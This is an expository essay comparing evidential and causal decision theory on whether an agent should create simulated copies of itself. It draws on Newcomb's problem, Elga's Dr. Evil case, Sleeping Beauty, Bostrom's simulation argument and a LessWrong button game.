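# Would an evidential decision theorist create simulated copies of itself?

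## Evidential and causal choice, and not knowing which copy you are

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Most decision theorists accept some version of the rule that the agent should maximize expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent scores each possible outcome by how good it would be, multiplies each score by a probability, and adds the results. Decision theorists disagree about which probability to use, and this disagreement has produced two main schools, evidential and causal decision theory.

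Evidential and causal decision theory give the same advice about most ordinary choices. They disagree when an act is evidence of a fact that it does not cause. In the standard examples, that fact is about the world outside the agent, such as what somebody put in a box yesterday. But an act can also be evidence of who the agent is. Suppose a computer could run a simulated copy of you whose experience at the moment of choice was indistinguishable from yours. You could not tell from that experience whether you were the copy or the original, the agent whose act creates the copies. If you did something that increases the number of copies, you would have some reason to think you were one of them. Deciding whether this could ever be a reason to do it, or not to do it, requires tools from decision theory and from the study of self-locating belief, which deals with uncertainty about who or when one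 is.

### Signs and causes

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act on which, if you learned that you had done it, you would expect the best outcome. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its classic form in 1965. The philosopher Brad Armendt writes Jeffrey's rule for the value V of an act A as a sum over the act's possible consequences C₁, C₂ and so on:

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) × V(A & Cᵢ)

The conditional probability P(Cᵢ | A) is the agent's degree of belief in the consequence Cᵢ, supposing that she performs A. It equals P(Cᵢ & A) divided by P(A).

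Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. It has several versions, which agree on the standard cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives David Lewis's version of 1981 as

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A)

Each Kᵢ is a causal hypothesis (Lewis calls it a "dependency hypothesis"), a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She is unsure which account is true, so she weights each by her probability for it. These weights are not conditional on the act A, so they stay the same however strongly A might indicate that one of the hypotheses is true.

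For a student deciding whether to study, the distinction makes no difference, because studying both causes a pass and indicates one. In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a choice can indicate an outcome without causing it. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it guessed that she would take both.

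| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the evidential expected values for an agent who is 95% confident in the prediction. If she takes one box, she expects the million with probability 0.95, so the act is worth 950,000. If she takes both, she gets 1,001,000 with probability 0.05 and 1,000 with probability 0.95, so the act is worth 51,000. EDT therefore favours one box, and with these prizes it does so whenever her confidence in the prediction is above 50.05%.

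For the causal calculation, let q be her probability that the million is already there. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

The case for one box is short. People who take one box nearly always leave with a million, people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand, and the agent wants money. Causal decision theorists answer that the first group were lucky in what the predictor set before them. The same textbook offers a comparison with air travel: business-class passengers are on average richer than those in economy, and yet buying the dearer ticket would not make anyone rich. It also asks the reader to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to do well. Full or empty, she would signal you to take both, so you know her advice without having to hear it. EDT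 thus recommends acting against what you know a better-informed well-wisher would tell you, and that is a real cost. After more than fifty years the two camps are no nearer to agreement. (The standard problem also leaves open how the predictor works, which turns out to matter if the method is to simulate the agent.)

Another person's choice can serve as evidence in the same way as the prediction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners in separate cells each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Confessing shortens your sentence whatever the other prisoner does, so CDT recommends it. Suppose, though, that the other prisoner thinks much as you do, and you are 80% confident she will choose whatever you choose. You should then expect to serve 4 years if you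 confess and 2.4 if you stay silent, so EDT recommends silence. Your silence doesn't affect her choice, but it is evidence that she will stay silent too. With a perfect duplicate in an identical situation, the 80% would rise to nearly 100%.

### One original and one copy

In both of these problems the agent knows who she is. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, by Adam Elga, describes a case in which the agent does not. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never deceives anyone. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the base, where it is reading the same message and having the same experiences. If the duplicate does not surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture it. Elga asks whether Dr. Evil, who cares nothing for duplicates,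 should surrender.

Dr. Evil knows everything relevant about what the world contains, including one Dr. Evil on the moon and one duplicate in a laboratory, but he doesn't know which one he is. A degree of belief about who or when you are within a world is a *self-locating credence*. Philosophers handle such credences with centered worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual and one time marked as "me, now". Elga counts two centered worlds as similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals could not tell their situations apart. His indifference principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Dr. Evil should therefore have 50% credence that he is the duplicate, and given what awaits the duplicate, he should surrender. With nine duplicates in the laboratory, his credence that he is a duplicate should be 90%.

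The principle requires you to divide your credence equally only among the agents in one possible world who share your evidence. It does not require equal credence in being an ordinary person and being a brain in a vat with the same experiences, because those two belong to different possible worlds, and you may think one sort of world far less likely than the other.

Elga also argues for exactly equal credence, rather than mere doubt. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man named Al and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no bearing on the duplication. When Al wakes, there are four possibilities: heads and he is Al, heads and he is the duplicate, tails and he is Al, or tails and he is the duplicate. His credence in heads should be 10%. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, since the coin had nothing to do with who he is. Elga argues that it should also be 10% if he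 learns only that *either* the coin fell heads and he is Al *or* it fell tails and he is the duplicate. Together, these three figures imply that each tails possibility gets 45% and each heads possibility gets 5%, so Al's credence that he is Al should be 50%.

Only the last of the three figures is disputable. Elga defends it with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake if the coin falls heads and only the duplicate wake if it falls tails. He argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should stay 10% confident in heads. But if Al had started out 90% sure of being Al, he would have given "heads and Al" and "tails and duplicate" 9% each, and on learning that one of the two was true he would move to 50% on heads. He stays at 10% only if he already divides his credence equally between being Al and being the duplicate, so an opponent can fairly say that the argument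 comes close to assuming what it was meant to prove.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, attacked the principle on broader grounds. He argued that indifference principles usually confuse risk, where there are odds to go by, with uncertainty, where there are none, and that they tend to produce incoherent results in certain paradoxical cases. He also criticised the notion of evidence that this principle relies on. Still, it is hard to see what could favour one candidate over the other when their experiences are identical. The more serious alternative to assigning 50% is to assign no definite probability, but an agent who does that cannot apply either of the formulas above.

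### When the number of observers is uncertain

The indifference principle divides credence within one world. You need a further rule if you are also unsure which world is actual and the candidates contain different numbers of people in your position. The two main rules in the literature are the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Who belongs in that class is disputed. You give each possible world the probability that an outsider would give it, then ask where in that world you are. Under SIA, you give more weight to possible worlds in proportion to how many observers in them have your evidence. The reference class then doesn't affect the result, as long as it includes everyone you might be.

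*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) compares the two using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin fell heads, that is her only awakening. If it fell tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Nobody tells her the day, and the awakenings feel the same. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin fell heads?

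| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If she reasons by SSA, she answers 1/2. She knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking, and she splits the 1/2 probability of tails evenly between the two days. If she reasons by SIA, she answers 1/3, because she could be having any of three equally likely awakenings, and only one of them happens if the coin lands heads.

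Long-run frequencies do not settle how confident Beauty should be of heads. If the experimenters repeated the procedure a thousand times, the coin would land heads in about half of the runs, and those runs would contain about a third of the awakenings. Both frequencies are correct. A better test is to suppose that Beauty learns it is Monday. She should then be 2/3 confident of heads by SSA and 1/2 by SIA. Since the experimenters could just as well wait until Monday night to toss the coin, SSA would have her give two-to-one odds on heads for a fair coin that has not yet been tossed, which seems to count against SSA. SIA has a comparably serious problem. If one cosmological theory implies a trillion times as many people in your situation as another, SIA multiplies its odds against the other by a trillion before anyone has made any astronomical observations. Armstrong concludes that probability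 is the wrong tool for such cases and that one should ask directly what to do, though what Beauty should do, such as which bets she should take, depends on further choices.

### The simulation argument

Nobody can at present make a conscious copy of anyone. The best-known reason for thinking that the possibility might concern us all the same comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. He considers civilizations that have reached a "posthuman" stage, with most of the technology that physical law and the supply of material and energy allow, and he asks how many of them would run ancestor simulations, that is, simulations of people like their own forebears. His conclusion is that at least one of the following is true:

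1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations have any interest in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

The reasoning is a matter of counting. Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach the posthuman stage, f_I the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations and can, and N the average number that such a civilization runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as an original history did, the fraction of all people who are simulated is

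f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Suppose only one civilization in a thousand both gets that far and takes an interest, and each of these runs a million simulations. Then f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. When N is very large, f_sim can be low only if one of the other two terms is almost zero. Bostrom gives reasons to expect N to be very large. He estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, while a computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² per second.

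Bostrom's argument needs two assumptions to get from claims about computers to a conclusion about us. The first is that a computer running the right program in enough detail would have conscious experiences. Bostrom assumes this but grants that it is not entirely uncontroversial. Under the second, which he calls a "bland indifference principle", your credence that you are simulated should be x if you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated and nothing in your own experience bears on whether you are one of them. This principle is broader than Elga's because it also covers people whose experiences differ. Bostrom compares the situation to a stretch of DNA that some percentage of the population carries without any outward effect. Until you are tested, your credence that you carry it should equal that percentage, even though no two carriers have the same mind.

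The simulation argument supports a disjunction of three claims, not the conclusion that we are simulated. Bostrom thought it sensible to spread one's credence roughly evenly over the three. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) repeats that a person can accept the argument and still reject the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. Under the argument, evidence against one claim raises the probability of the others. For example, Bostrom wrote in the 2003 paper that if we went on to create ancestor simulations ourselves, that would be strong evidence against the first two claims, and we would have to conclude that we live in a simulation.

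### Whose good counts

An agent's credence about who she is affects her choice only in combination with her values, which may be self-regarding or impartial. An agent with *self-regarding values* cares only about what happens to whichever agent she turns out to be. An agent with *impartial values* cares about what happens to the original and all the copies, whichever one she is.

Suppose the day ahead is worth 2 to an original and 10 to her copy. A self-regarding agent who does not know which she is expects 6, and would be glad to learn that she is the copy. For an impartial agent, the day is worth 12 in total, and learning which she is changes nothing. If the agent is self-regarding, the original and the copy would both describe their aim as "the best for me", but they want different things. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country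 right or wrong".

These values interact with the choice between EDT and CDT. In Armstrong's discussion of Sleeping Beauty, the Monday awakening can give up one chocolate so that the Tuesday awakening gets three, and it is not obvious that she would. We can adapt the case so that an original and a copy choose at the same time, each either keeping one chocolate or giving the other three. An impartial agent gives under either theory, because three is more than one. A self-regarding causal decision theorist keeps hers, because her choice doesn't affect what the other gives. A self-regarding evidential decision theorist gives, because her giving is evidence that the other is giving too, so she expects three chocolates instead of one.

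In that example both agents already exist, and one agent's act is evidence about what the other does. Dr. Evil likewise did not create his duplicate. If the number of copies instead depends on the agent's own act, the possibility that she is a copy can get more weight in Jeffrey's sum when she supposes that she performs the act. In Lewis's sum that weight cannot increase in this way, because she is already either the original or a copy when she chooses, and her act cannot cause that to change. If she has self-regarding values and copies fare better than originals, can an act be worth doing because it raises the probability that she is a copy?

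## A button that creates simulated copies: where the two theories disagree

*Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a post by the user pallas on the web forum LessWrong, gives a small example with fixed payoffs, which makes the question easier to judge. In this example the copies fare worse than the original, so the question becomes whether an act can be worth *avoiding* because it raises the probability that you are a copy.

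### The game

An agent sits in front of a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer runs 1,000 simulated copies of her, and if she presses "not sim", it runs none. Each copy sees what looks like the same computer and buttons, and cannot tell from her experience that she is simulated. The copies' buttons do not create further copies, so there are never more than 1,001 agents.

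| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.9 |
| Copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Every agent knows all this and cares only about her own payoff. Pallas adds that the agents will all press the same button, because they are identical and face what seems to be the same situation.

After some readers complained that identical agents cannot have separate utility functions, Pallas restated the game in money. The original gets $10 for "sim" or $9 for "not sim", a copy gets $2 or $1 for the same choices, and each agent wants as much money as possible for herself. These amounts are ten times the payoffs in the first version, so the calculations lead to the same conclusions.

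One objection applies even when the payoffs are in dollars. A commenter held that a utility function should score whole histories of the world, and that a history should get the same score whoever you are in it. If that is right, the self-regarding values in this game are incoherent. Another commenter replied that the agents do share one function, but that it scores a history together with a marked individual. For example, "I am the original and she presses sim" gets 1, while "I am a copy and she presses sim" gets 0.2. In the terms used above, it is a function on centered worlds. The commenter disliked this answer but saw no obvious way to reject it. A problem with rejecting it is that Dr. Evil's wish to avoid being tortured himself would become incoherent as soon as somebody duplicated him.

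### The evidential calculation

If the agent presses "not sim", then the original pressed "not sim" too, because the original and any copies all press the same button. There are therefore no copies, so the agent must be the original, and she gets 0.9. The 0.1 in the table is not used in the calculation, since a copy who presses "not sim" cannot exist.

If she presses "sim", 1,001 agents share her evidence, so by the indifference principle her credence that she is the original should be 1/1,001.

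V(sim) = (1/1,001) × 1 + (1,000/1,001) × 0.2 = 201/1,001 ≈ 0.201

V(not sim) = 0.9

EDT therefore recommends "not sim" by a wide margin. In the money version, she expects about $2.01 if she presses "sim" and $9 if she doesn't.

SSA and SIA both give this result, although they gave different answers in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Before the agent supposes anything about her choice, the two rules would assign different probabilities to her living in a world with copies. But once she supposes that she presses "sim", only worlds with 1,001 agents are left, and both rules divide her credence equally among those agents.

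EDT would recommend against pressing "sim" even if it created one copy instead of a thousand. With one copy, "sim" is worth (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, which is below 0.9. More copies push the value down towards 0.2, but the first accounts for half of the total fall. Being a copy lowers her payoff by 0.8, while pressing "sim" raises it by 0.1 if she is the original. EDT therefore recommends against "sim" whenever her credence that she is a copy, conditional on pressing it, exceeds one in eight.

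The two values are not equally well supported, however. *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "I am certain that I am not a simulation". The speaker might mean that her experiences are incompatible with being simulated, which an outsider could assess. Or she might mean that she is one of the unsimulated observers in her reference class, which is a claim about who she is. According to the paper, she can be certain of the first claim in one case without having to be nearly certain that she is not a simulation in another, very similar case.

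If the agent supposes that she presses "not sim", she can be sure that she is the original because there would be no copies, and an outsider could confirm that. But the figure of 1/1,001 depends on the indifference principle. An agent who rejected the principle and had no definite credence about who she was would know only that "sim" was worth between 0.2 and 1. Since the value of "not sim", 0.9, lies inside that range, EDT would not rank the two options.

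### The causal calculation

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes CDT as holding fixed whatever is outside the agent's control. The agent here has no control over which of the 1,001 agents she is. Let q be her credence that she is the original.

EU(sim) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8q

EU(not sim) = q × 0.9 + (1 − q) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.8q

"Sim" is better by 0.1 for every value of q, so CDT recommends it.

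A causal decision theorist who is sure that she will press "sim" has a q of 1/1,001 and expects about 0.201 from pressing it, just as an evidential decision theorist does. The theories disagree about what she gives up by pressing it. She gives up 0.9 according to the evidential calculation, because she would have been the original if she had pressed "not sim". The causal calculation gives only about 0.101, because she is almost certainly a copy already, and a copy who pressed "not sim" would have got 0.1.

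Causal decision theory recommends "sim" whatever the value of q. If she is the original, "sim" gets her 1 instead of 0.9, and if she is a copy, it gets her 0.2 instead of 0.1. "Sim" is better in both cases, so it *dominates* "not sim", and the argument applies even to an agent with no definite credence about who she is.

### The dominance argument and its limits

A commenter under the post gave this dominance argument and concluded that the game was not interesting. Another replied that the same reasoning supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

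| | Newcomb's problem | The button game |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant act | Take both boxes | Press "sim" |
| What it adds in every case | $1,000 | 0.1 |
| Bad news that it brings | The opaque box is probably empty | She is probably a copy |
| What the bad news costs | $1,000,000 | 0.8 |

Pallas agreed with the comparison and used it to support the evidential view. In both problems, Pallas wrote, the agent's action "influences" the state she is in, so dominance alone gives the wrong answer. Pallas admitted that many people dislike this use of "influences".

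Dominance reasoning is sound only if the states do not depend on the act. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she would rather have spent the evening at the cinema than studying. This is a mistake, because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. The two theories interpret "depend" differently. In the button game, the agent's probability of being the original is 1 if she supposes that she presses "not sim" and 1/1,001 if she supposes that she presses "sim". The state therefore depends on the act evidentially but not causally, since pressing a button does not turn an original into a copy. The dominance argument thus persuades only those who already think that causal dependence is the kind that matters.

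Causal decision theorists can also appeal to a well-informed friend who knows whether the agent is biological or simulated and wants her to have as much money as possible. The friend would tell her to press "sim" in either case. An agent who follows EDT acts against this advice, as in Newcomb's problem, even though she can work it out for herself.

Pallas also asks what happens if the computer waits a year before running the simulations. The copies still believe that it is the earlier year, so an agent who doesn't know whether she is a copy doesn't know what year it is. She should be 99.9% confident that a year has passed without her noticing if she supposes that she presses "sim", and certain that it hasn't if she supposes that she presses "not sim". Pallas asks whether she can then "choose" which year it is. The probabilities are the same as before, but it is harder to accept that she influences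 the date.

One reader tentatively suggested that preferring "not sim" resembles falling for Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every subgroup is reversed in the total. If 1,000 players press "sim", the result is 1,000 originals with 1 each and a million copies with 0.2 each, an average of about 0.201. If another 1,000 press "not sim", they remain 1,000 originals with 0.9 each. Originals and copies both do better by pressing "sim", but nearly everyone who has pressed "sim" is a copy, which lowers the average.

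The same pattern appears in medicine when doctors give an effective drug mainly to their sickest patients. People who take the drug then recover less often than people who don't, even though it helps both the mildly and the gravely ill. A patient who decides for herself has no reason to refuse the drug, because her choice isn't evidence of how ill she is. The agent at the button can't break the correlation by deciding for herself, because any copies of her reach their decision the same way she does, and they exist only if that decision is "sim". So the numbers do fit Simpson's paradox, but this doesn't prove that EDT is wrong about what they imply.

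A comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma is more awkward for EDT. *On Functional Decision Theory*, which discusses a rival to both EDT and CDT, describes a version in which the prisoners are a woman called Twinky and her clone, neither of whom cares about the other. As in the ordinary version, dominance reasoning leads both to confess, which leaves both worse off than if they had stayed silent. This is much of why people doubt that reasoning. In the button game, if everyone presses "sim", the original gets 1 instead of 0.9, and each copy gets 0.2 where otherwise she would not have existed. As a commenter who couldn't see why the game was puzzling rightly pointed out, an evidential decision theorist cannot point to anyone who would have had a larger payoff if everyone had pressed "not sim".

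### Changing what the agent cares about

The disagreement depends on self-regarding values. One commenter replaced them with a single utility function that all the agents share and that adds up everybody's payoffs. "Sim" is then worth 1 + 1,000 × 0.2 = 201 and "not sim" is worth 0.9, so EDT recommends "sim". CDT does too, although the commenter tentatively suspected otherwise. If the agent is the original, pressing "sim" causes a thousand extra positive payoffs, and if she is a copy, it adds 0.1 to the total. For an impartial agent who cared about the *average* payoff, EDT would compare 0.201 for "sim" with 0.9 for "not sim" and recommend "not sim", as it does for the self-regarding agent.

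The agent could also care about one particular person under a fixed description. A commenter imagines that D, who wants to be king of the universe, is about to step into a copying machine. Before going in, D could change the wish "that I be king" into "that D be king", so that the copy would also want D to be king. If every agent in the button game cared only about the original's payoff, each would value "sim" at 1 and "not sim" at 0.9, and EDT would recommend "sim". EDT therefore avoids the button because the agent's desire is about "I", which refers to whoever has the desire.

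When she decides can also matter. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes an "updateful" agent, who acts on the credences she has when she acts, from an "updateless" one, who follows whichever policy was best according to some prior. The evidential calculation above is for an updateful agent sitting at the buttons. Suppose instead that she could bind herself the evening before, and that the simulations begin only when the game does. A copy would remember that evening but would not have lived through it, so that evening she knows she is the original. If she cares only about the person who will wake up in her own bed, binding herself to "sim" gets that person 1, and "not sim" gets her 0.9. She would therefore bind herself to press "sim", even though she would refuse to press it the next morning.

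That conclusion depends on an assumption about personal identity. One commenter pointed out that if psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time, each copy is as much her continuation as the original is. If she gave all 1,001 continuations equal weight, she would compare 0.201 with 0.9 in the evening as well, and her plan would match her later choice.

Self-regarding agents can also disagree over much higher stakes. Another participant in the thread asked whether people would still press "sim" if the copies got a horrible punishment instead of a mild reward. Suppose a copy gets −99.9 for "sim" and −100 for "not sim", while the original's payoffs stay the same. CDT still recommends "sim", by the same 0.1. Under EDT, "sim" is now worth about −99.8, so EDT recommends "not sim" even more strongly. Dr. Evil could hope to escape torture by surrendering, but here a copy suffers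 almost equally whichever button she presses. It is hard to imagine pressing "sim" calmly in this version, and a causal decision theorist has to explain the reluctance either as sympathy for the copies, which the example rules out, or as a mistake.

### When the copies fare better

Adding the same amount to both of a copy's payoffs can change the ranking in the evidential calculation, but never in the causal one. If copies do well enough, EDT will recommend creating them. In another case discussed on LessWrong, an agent knows that she will be fired tomorrow unless a quantum event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 occurs. She has enough computing power to run a million simulations of the world that start with her in her present state and in which the event occurs.

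As in the button game, the copies cannot tell that they are simulated, they make the same choice as the original, and their choices don't create anyone. The agent cares only about whether she herself keeps her job, and a simulated job is as good to her as any other. If she doesn't run the simulations, she is the original, and her chance of rescue is 0.001. If she does run them, there are 1,000,001 agents in her position, and a million of them are certain to be rescued.

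P(rescue | run) = (0.001 + 1,000,000)/1,000,001 ≈ 0.999999

P(rescue | don't run) = 0.001

EDT recommends that she run the simulations, even if they cost almost as much as keeping her job is worth to her. If keeping it is worth $100,000, she should be willing to pay nearly $99,900. Even a single simulation would raise her chance of rescue to just over one half.

For the causal calculation, let q again be her credence that she is the original. Her chance of rescue is q × 0.001 + (1 − q) × 1 whether or not she runs the simulations. If she is the original, they have no effect on her job, and if she is a copy, her rescue is already programmed. CDT is therefore indifferent when the simulations are free and recommends against them if they cost her anything.

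So an evidential decision theorist can have a reason to create copies just because she would then expect to be one of them. Creating them doesn't help the original, who has a 99.9% chance of being fired either way. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reports that causal decision theorists object to such recommendations as "managing the news". Whether that charge is fair here depends on whether the rescued copies count as an improvement or only as a comforting thought. A commenter under pallas's post described a larger version, in which a civilization simulates its ancestors and gives them a pleasant afterlife.

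### Is the reasoning circular?

Some readers of the post suspected that the evidential calculation is circular. The agent's calculation determines which button she presses, and the button determines how likely she is to be a simulation. But that likelihood is an input to the calculation, so she seems to need the answer before she can begin.

Another commenter answered by evaluating each option separately. You first assume that you press "sim", work out how likely you would then be to be a simulation, and use that probability to calculate the expected utility of "sim". You then do the same for "not sim". The expected utilities are 0.201 for "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim", so you choose "not sim". You don't need to know beforehand which button you will press.

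Jeffrey's rule conditions each probability in its sum on the act, so the agent never has to estimate how likely she is to perform it. That probability must still be above zero, because calculating a conditional probability means dividing by it. An agent already certain that she would press "not sim" could not use the formula to evaluate "sim". But while she is still deliberating, she can reasonably leave both options open.

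A more technical form of the worry appealed to the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever finish running. No program can solve it in every case. If the computer simulates the agent, it also simulates her attempt to work out what the computer will do, which might seem to start an endless regress. But the agent doesn't need to simulate the computer, because she has a full description of the fixed instructions it follows and can work out from that what follows from each button.

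Changing the payoffs does create a real circle, but for the causal decision theorist. One commenter wondered whether pallas had meant to reward the copies for pressing "not sim". Suppose a copy gets 0.1 for "sim" and 0.2 for "not sim", while the original still gets 1 for "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim". Neither button dominates now. The causal decision theorist does better with "sim" if q, her probability of being the original, is above one half, and with "not sim" if it is below. If she expects to press "sim", she concludes that she is almost certainly a copy, and so prefers "not sim". But as she comes to expect that she will press "not sim", she concludes that she is the original, and so prefers "sim" again.

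Her deliberation can settle only if she randomizes, pressing "sim" with a probability that makes q exactly one half. That probability depends on how she reasons about worlds with different numbers of observers. It is about 50% if she reasons by SSA with only the agents in the game in her reference class. It is only 0.1% if she reasons by SIA, because SIA gives much more weight to the worlds with copies. An evidential decision theorist who has to choose one button outright doesn't have this difficulty. "Sim" is now worth about 0.101 to her and "not sim" is still worth 0.9, so she presses "not sim".

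## Whether creating copies improves the outcome or only the news

An agent who pays almost $99,900 to simulate her own rescue gets nothing for her money if she is the original. In 1981 David Lewis accused evidential decision theorists of "managing the news", that is, of choosing an act because it would be good news about something that it cannot affect. Applied to copying, his charge rests on three premises:

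1. The original's fate is the same whether or not copies exist.
2. Creating copies therefore changes only what the agent can know about herself.
3. An agent has no reason to do something, or to avoid it, merely because of how it would change what she can know.

If these are true, EDT is wrong both to recommend the simulated rescue and to recommend against "sim", the button that gives 1 instead of 0.9 to the original and creates a thousand copies who get 0.2 each.

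Two commenters under *Simulation argument meets decision theory* supported the charge by comparing the creation of copies to destroying evidence of global warming. One thought that a civilization giving its simulated ancestors a pleasant afterlife was much like a man destroying such evidence so that everyone else would predict a lower probability of catastrophe. The other applied the comparison to the "sim" button. If you wiped the strongest evidence of warming from everyone's mind, people would expect less warming but get just as much. An agent who presses "sim" likewise stops being certain that she is the original, which lowers the payoff she expects but does her no harm, so the commenter concluded that she should press it.

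This comparison is unfair to EDT in one respect, because an evidential decision theorist would not destroy the evidence. Suppose she thinks a climate catastrophe is 60% likely, and knows that everyone, including her, would say 20% once the evidence was gone. Jeffrey's rule uses her present probability, conditional on her destroying the evidence. That is still 60%, since destroying the evidence is not itself evidence against a catastrophe. In the button case, however, her present probabilities do depend on which button she supposes she presses. She doesn't know which agent she is, and if she supposes that she presses "sim", she should be almost certain that she is a copy.

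The comparison fits an agent who knows that she is the original when she presses the button and loses that knowledge only afterwards. But if she cares about what the original gets, EDT also recommends "sim" to her, because she is comparing 1 with 0.9. EDT and the commenter disagree only when the agent is already unsure who she is, and in that case the objection is the familiar one from Newcomb's problem.

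### What copying changes besides the evidence

Copying changes the outcome as well as what the agent can know, unlike destroying the evidence of warming, which leaves the same people on the same planet. Running the rescue simulations adds a million agents who keep their jobs, and they are as much a part of the outcome as the original is. For an agent with impartial values, this fully answers the objection. She would be running the simulations to make the world better, and CDT would also recommend running them.

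The answer is much less useful to an agent with self-regarding values, because running the simulations does nothing for her own job, whether she is the original or a copy.

Once the evidence of warming is gone, people who expect a mild future are mistaken more often. In contrast, if the agent runs the rescue simulations, 1,000,001 agents expect to keep their jobs, and at least a million of them are right. The news she gets is accurate, so she isn't deceiving herself. But Lewis's complaint doesn't depend on self-deception, since people who take one box in Newcomb's problem are also right to expect a million dollars.

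One commenter under pallas's post tried to separate what an agent should expect from what is real, using a "two-fluid model". The first fluid is the probability that you are a particular person, and the second is how much a person or an outcome exists. The two usually go together, but they can differ. Someone who plays Russian roulette for high stakes because she reasons that she will never experience being dead has confused what she will see with what will happen. Similarly, the more copies somebody makes of you, the less likely you are to be any particular one, but you don't exist any less. The commenter's rule was to do what is best for whoever you think you are, using the first fluid to decide who that is and the second to value the outcomes. The commenter admitted that this rule fails in the button case. The probability of being each agent depends on the choice, so the agent can't first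 settle whom she is choosing for.

Denying that a thousand identical computations contain more experience than one might not avoid the puzzle. *The Anthropic Trilemma*, another LessWrong post, describes a case in which you split a trillion times and each copy sees a slightly different scene, so the copies are no longer identical. You might then still have "anthropic psychic powers", an apparent ability to steer what you experience by multiplying yourself.

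News can also have value in itself, because hope is pleasant. Commenters discussed an example under *Treating anthropic selfish preferences as an extension of TDT*, a LessWrong post about selfish agents who can be copied. Someone in a freezing wind resolves to simulate that minute again once he is a computer upload in a tropical paradise, and then to let the simulated person step out into paradise. One commenter valued the freezing minute at 0 without hope, 6 with an even chance of relief and 8 with near-certain relief, and a minute in paradise at 10.

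If the upload repeats the minute once, he gets two hopeful minutes worth 12 in total. Without the repetition, he would have had one hopeless minute and one in paradise, worth 10. If he repeats it 999 times, he gets 1,000 minutes worth 8,000 instead of 9,990. So one repetition is worthwhile, but 999 are not. The resolution causes the hope, so a causal decision theorist could value it too. But the upload has to keep the resolution after he has already enjoyed the hope, and that means giving up a minute of paradise. The commenter compared him to a stranded traveller who gets a lift by promising to pay later, and then has to decide whether to pay.

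Another participant doubted that swearing to run the simulations brings much news. Before you swear, there is already some chance that you will swear and keep your word, so swearing can greatly raise your probability of paradise only if you were very unlikely to swear. But even if your decision doesn't surprise you much, the two options can still differ in value under EDT, which compares what you should expect if you swear with what you should expect if you don't.

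### Whose winnings count

The most popular argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is to ask people who take both, "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?" We can ask agents who make copies the same question. Suppose the rescue simulations cost $50,000, keeping the job is worth $100,000, and a copy pays, in simulation, the same price as the original.

| Whose winnings count | Press "sim" | Press "not sim" | Run rescue simulations | Don't run them |
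|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original's | 1 | 0.9 | −$49,900 | $100 |
| The average agent's | about 0.201 | 0.9 | about $50,000 | $100 |

Followers of EDT do worse in both cases if only the original's winnings count, but better in both if the average agent's winnings count. The original passes up 0.1 at the buttons, and pays $50,000 for simulations that don't change the original's chance of being fired.

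The causal decision theorist has a good reason to count only originals. In Newcomb's problem, the same people play whatever they choose, and those who take one box leave richer. In the button case, choosing "sim" adds players, who account for the low average. A fair comparison is therefore between originals who pressed "sim" and originals who didn't.

The evidential decision theorist can reply that an agent at the buttons doesn't know that she is an original, so she can't assume that the original's winnings are hers. Nearly everyone who has pressed "sim" in her position has received 0.2. That fairly describes what she should expect, but it doesn't show that pressing "sim" made anyone poorer. The question about riches was supposed to avoid this dispute because anyone can count money, but here people who disagree about EDT can also disagree about whose money to count.

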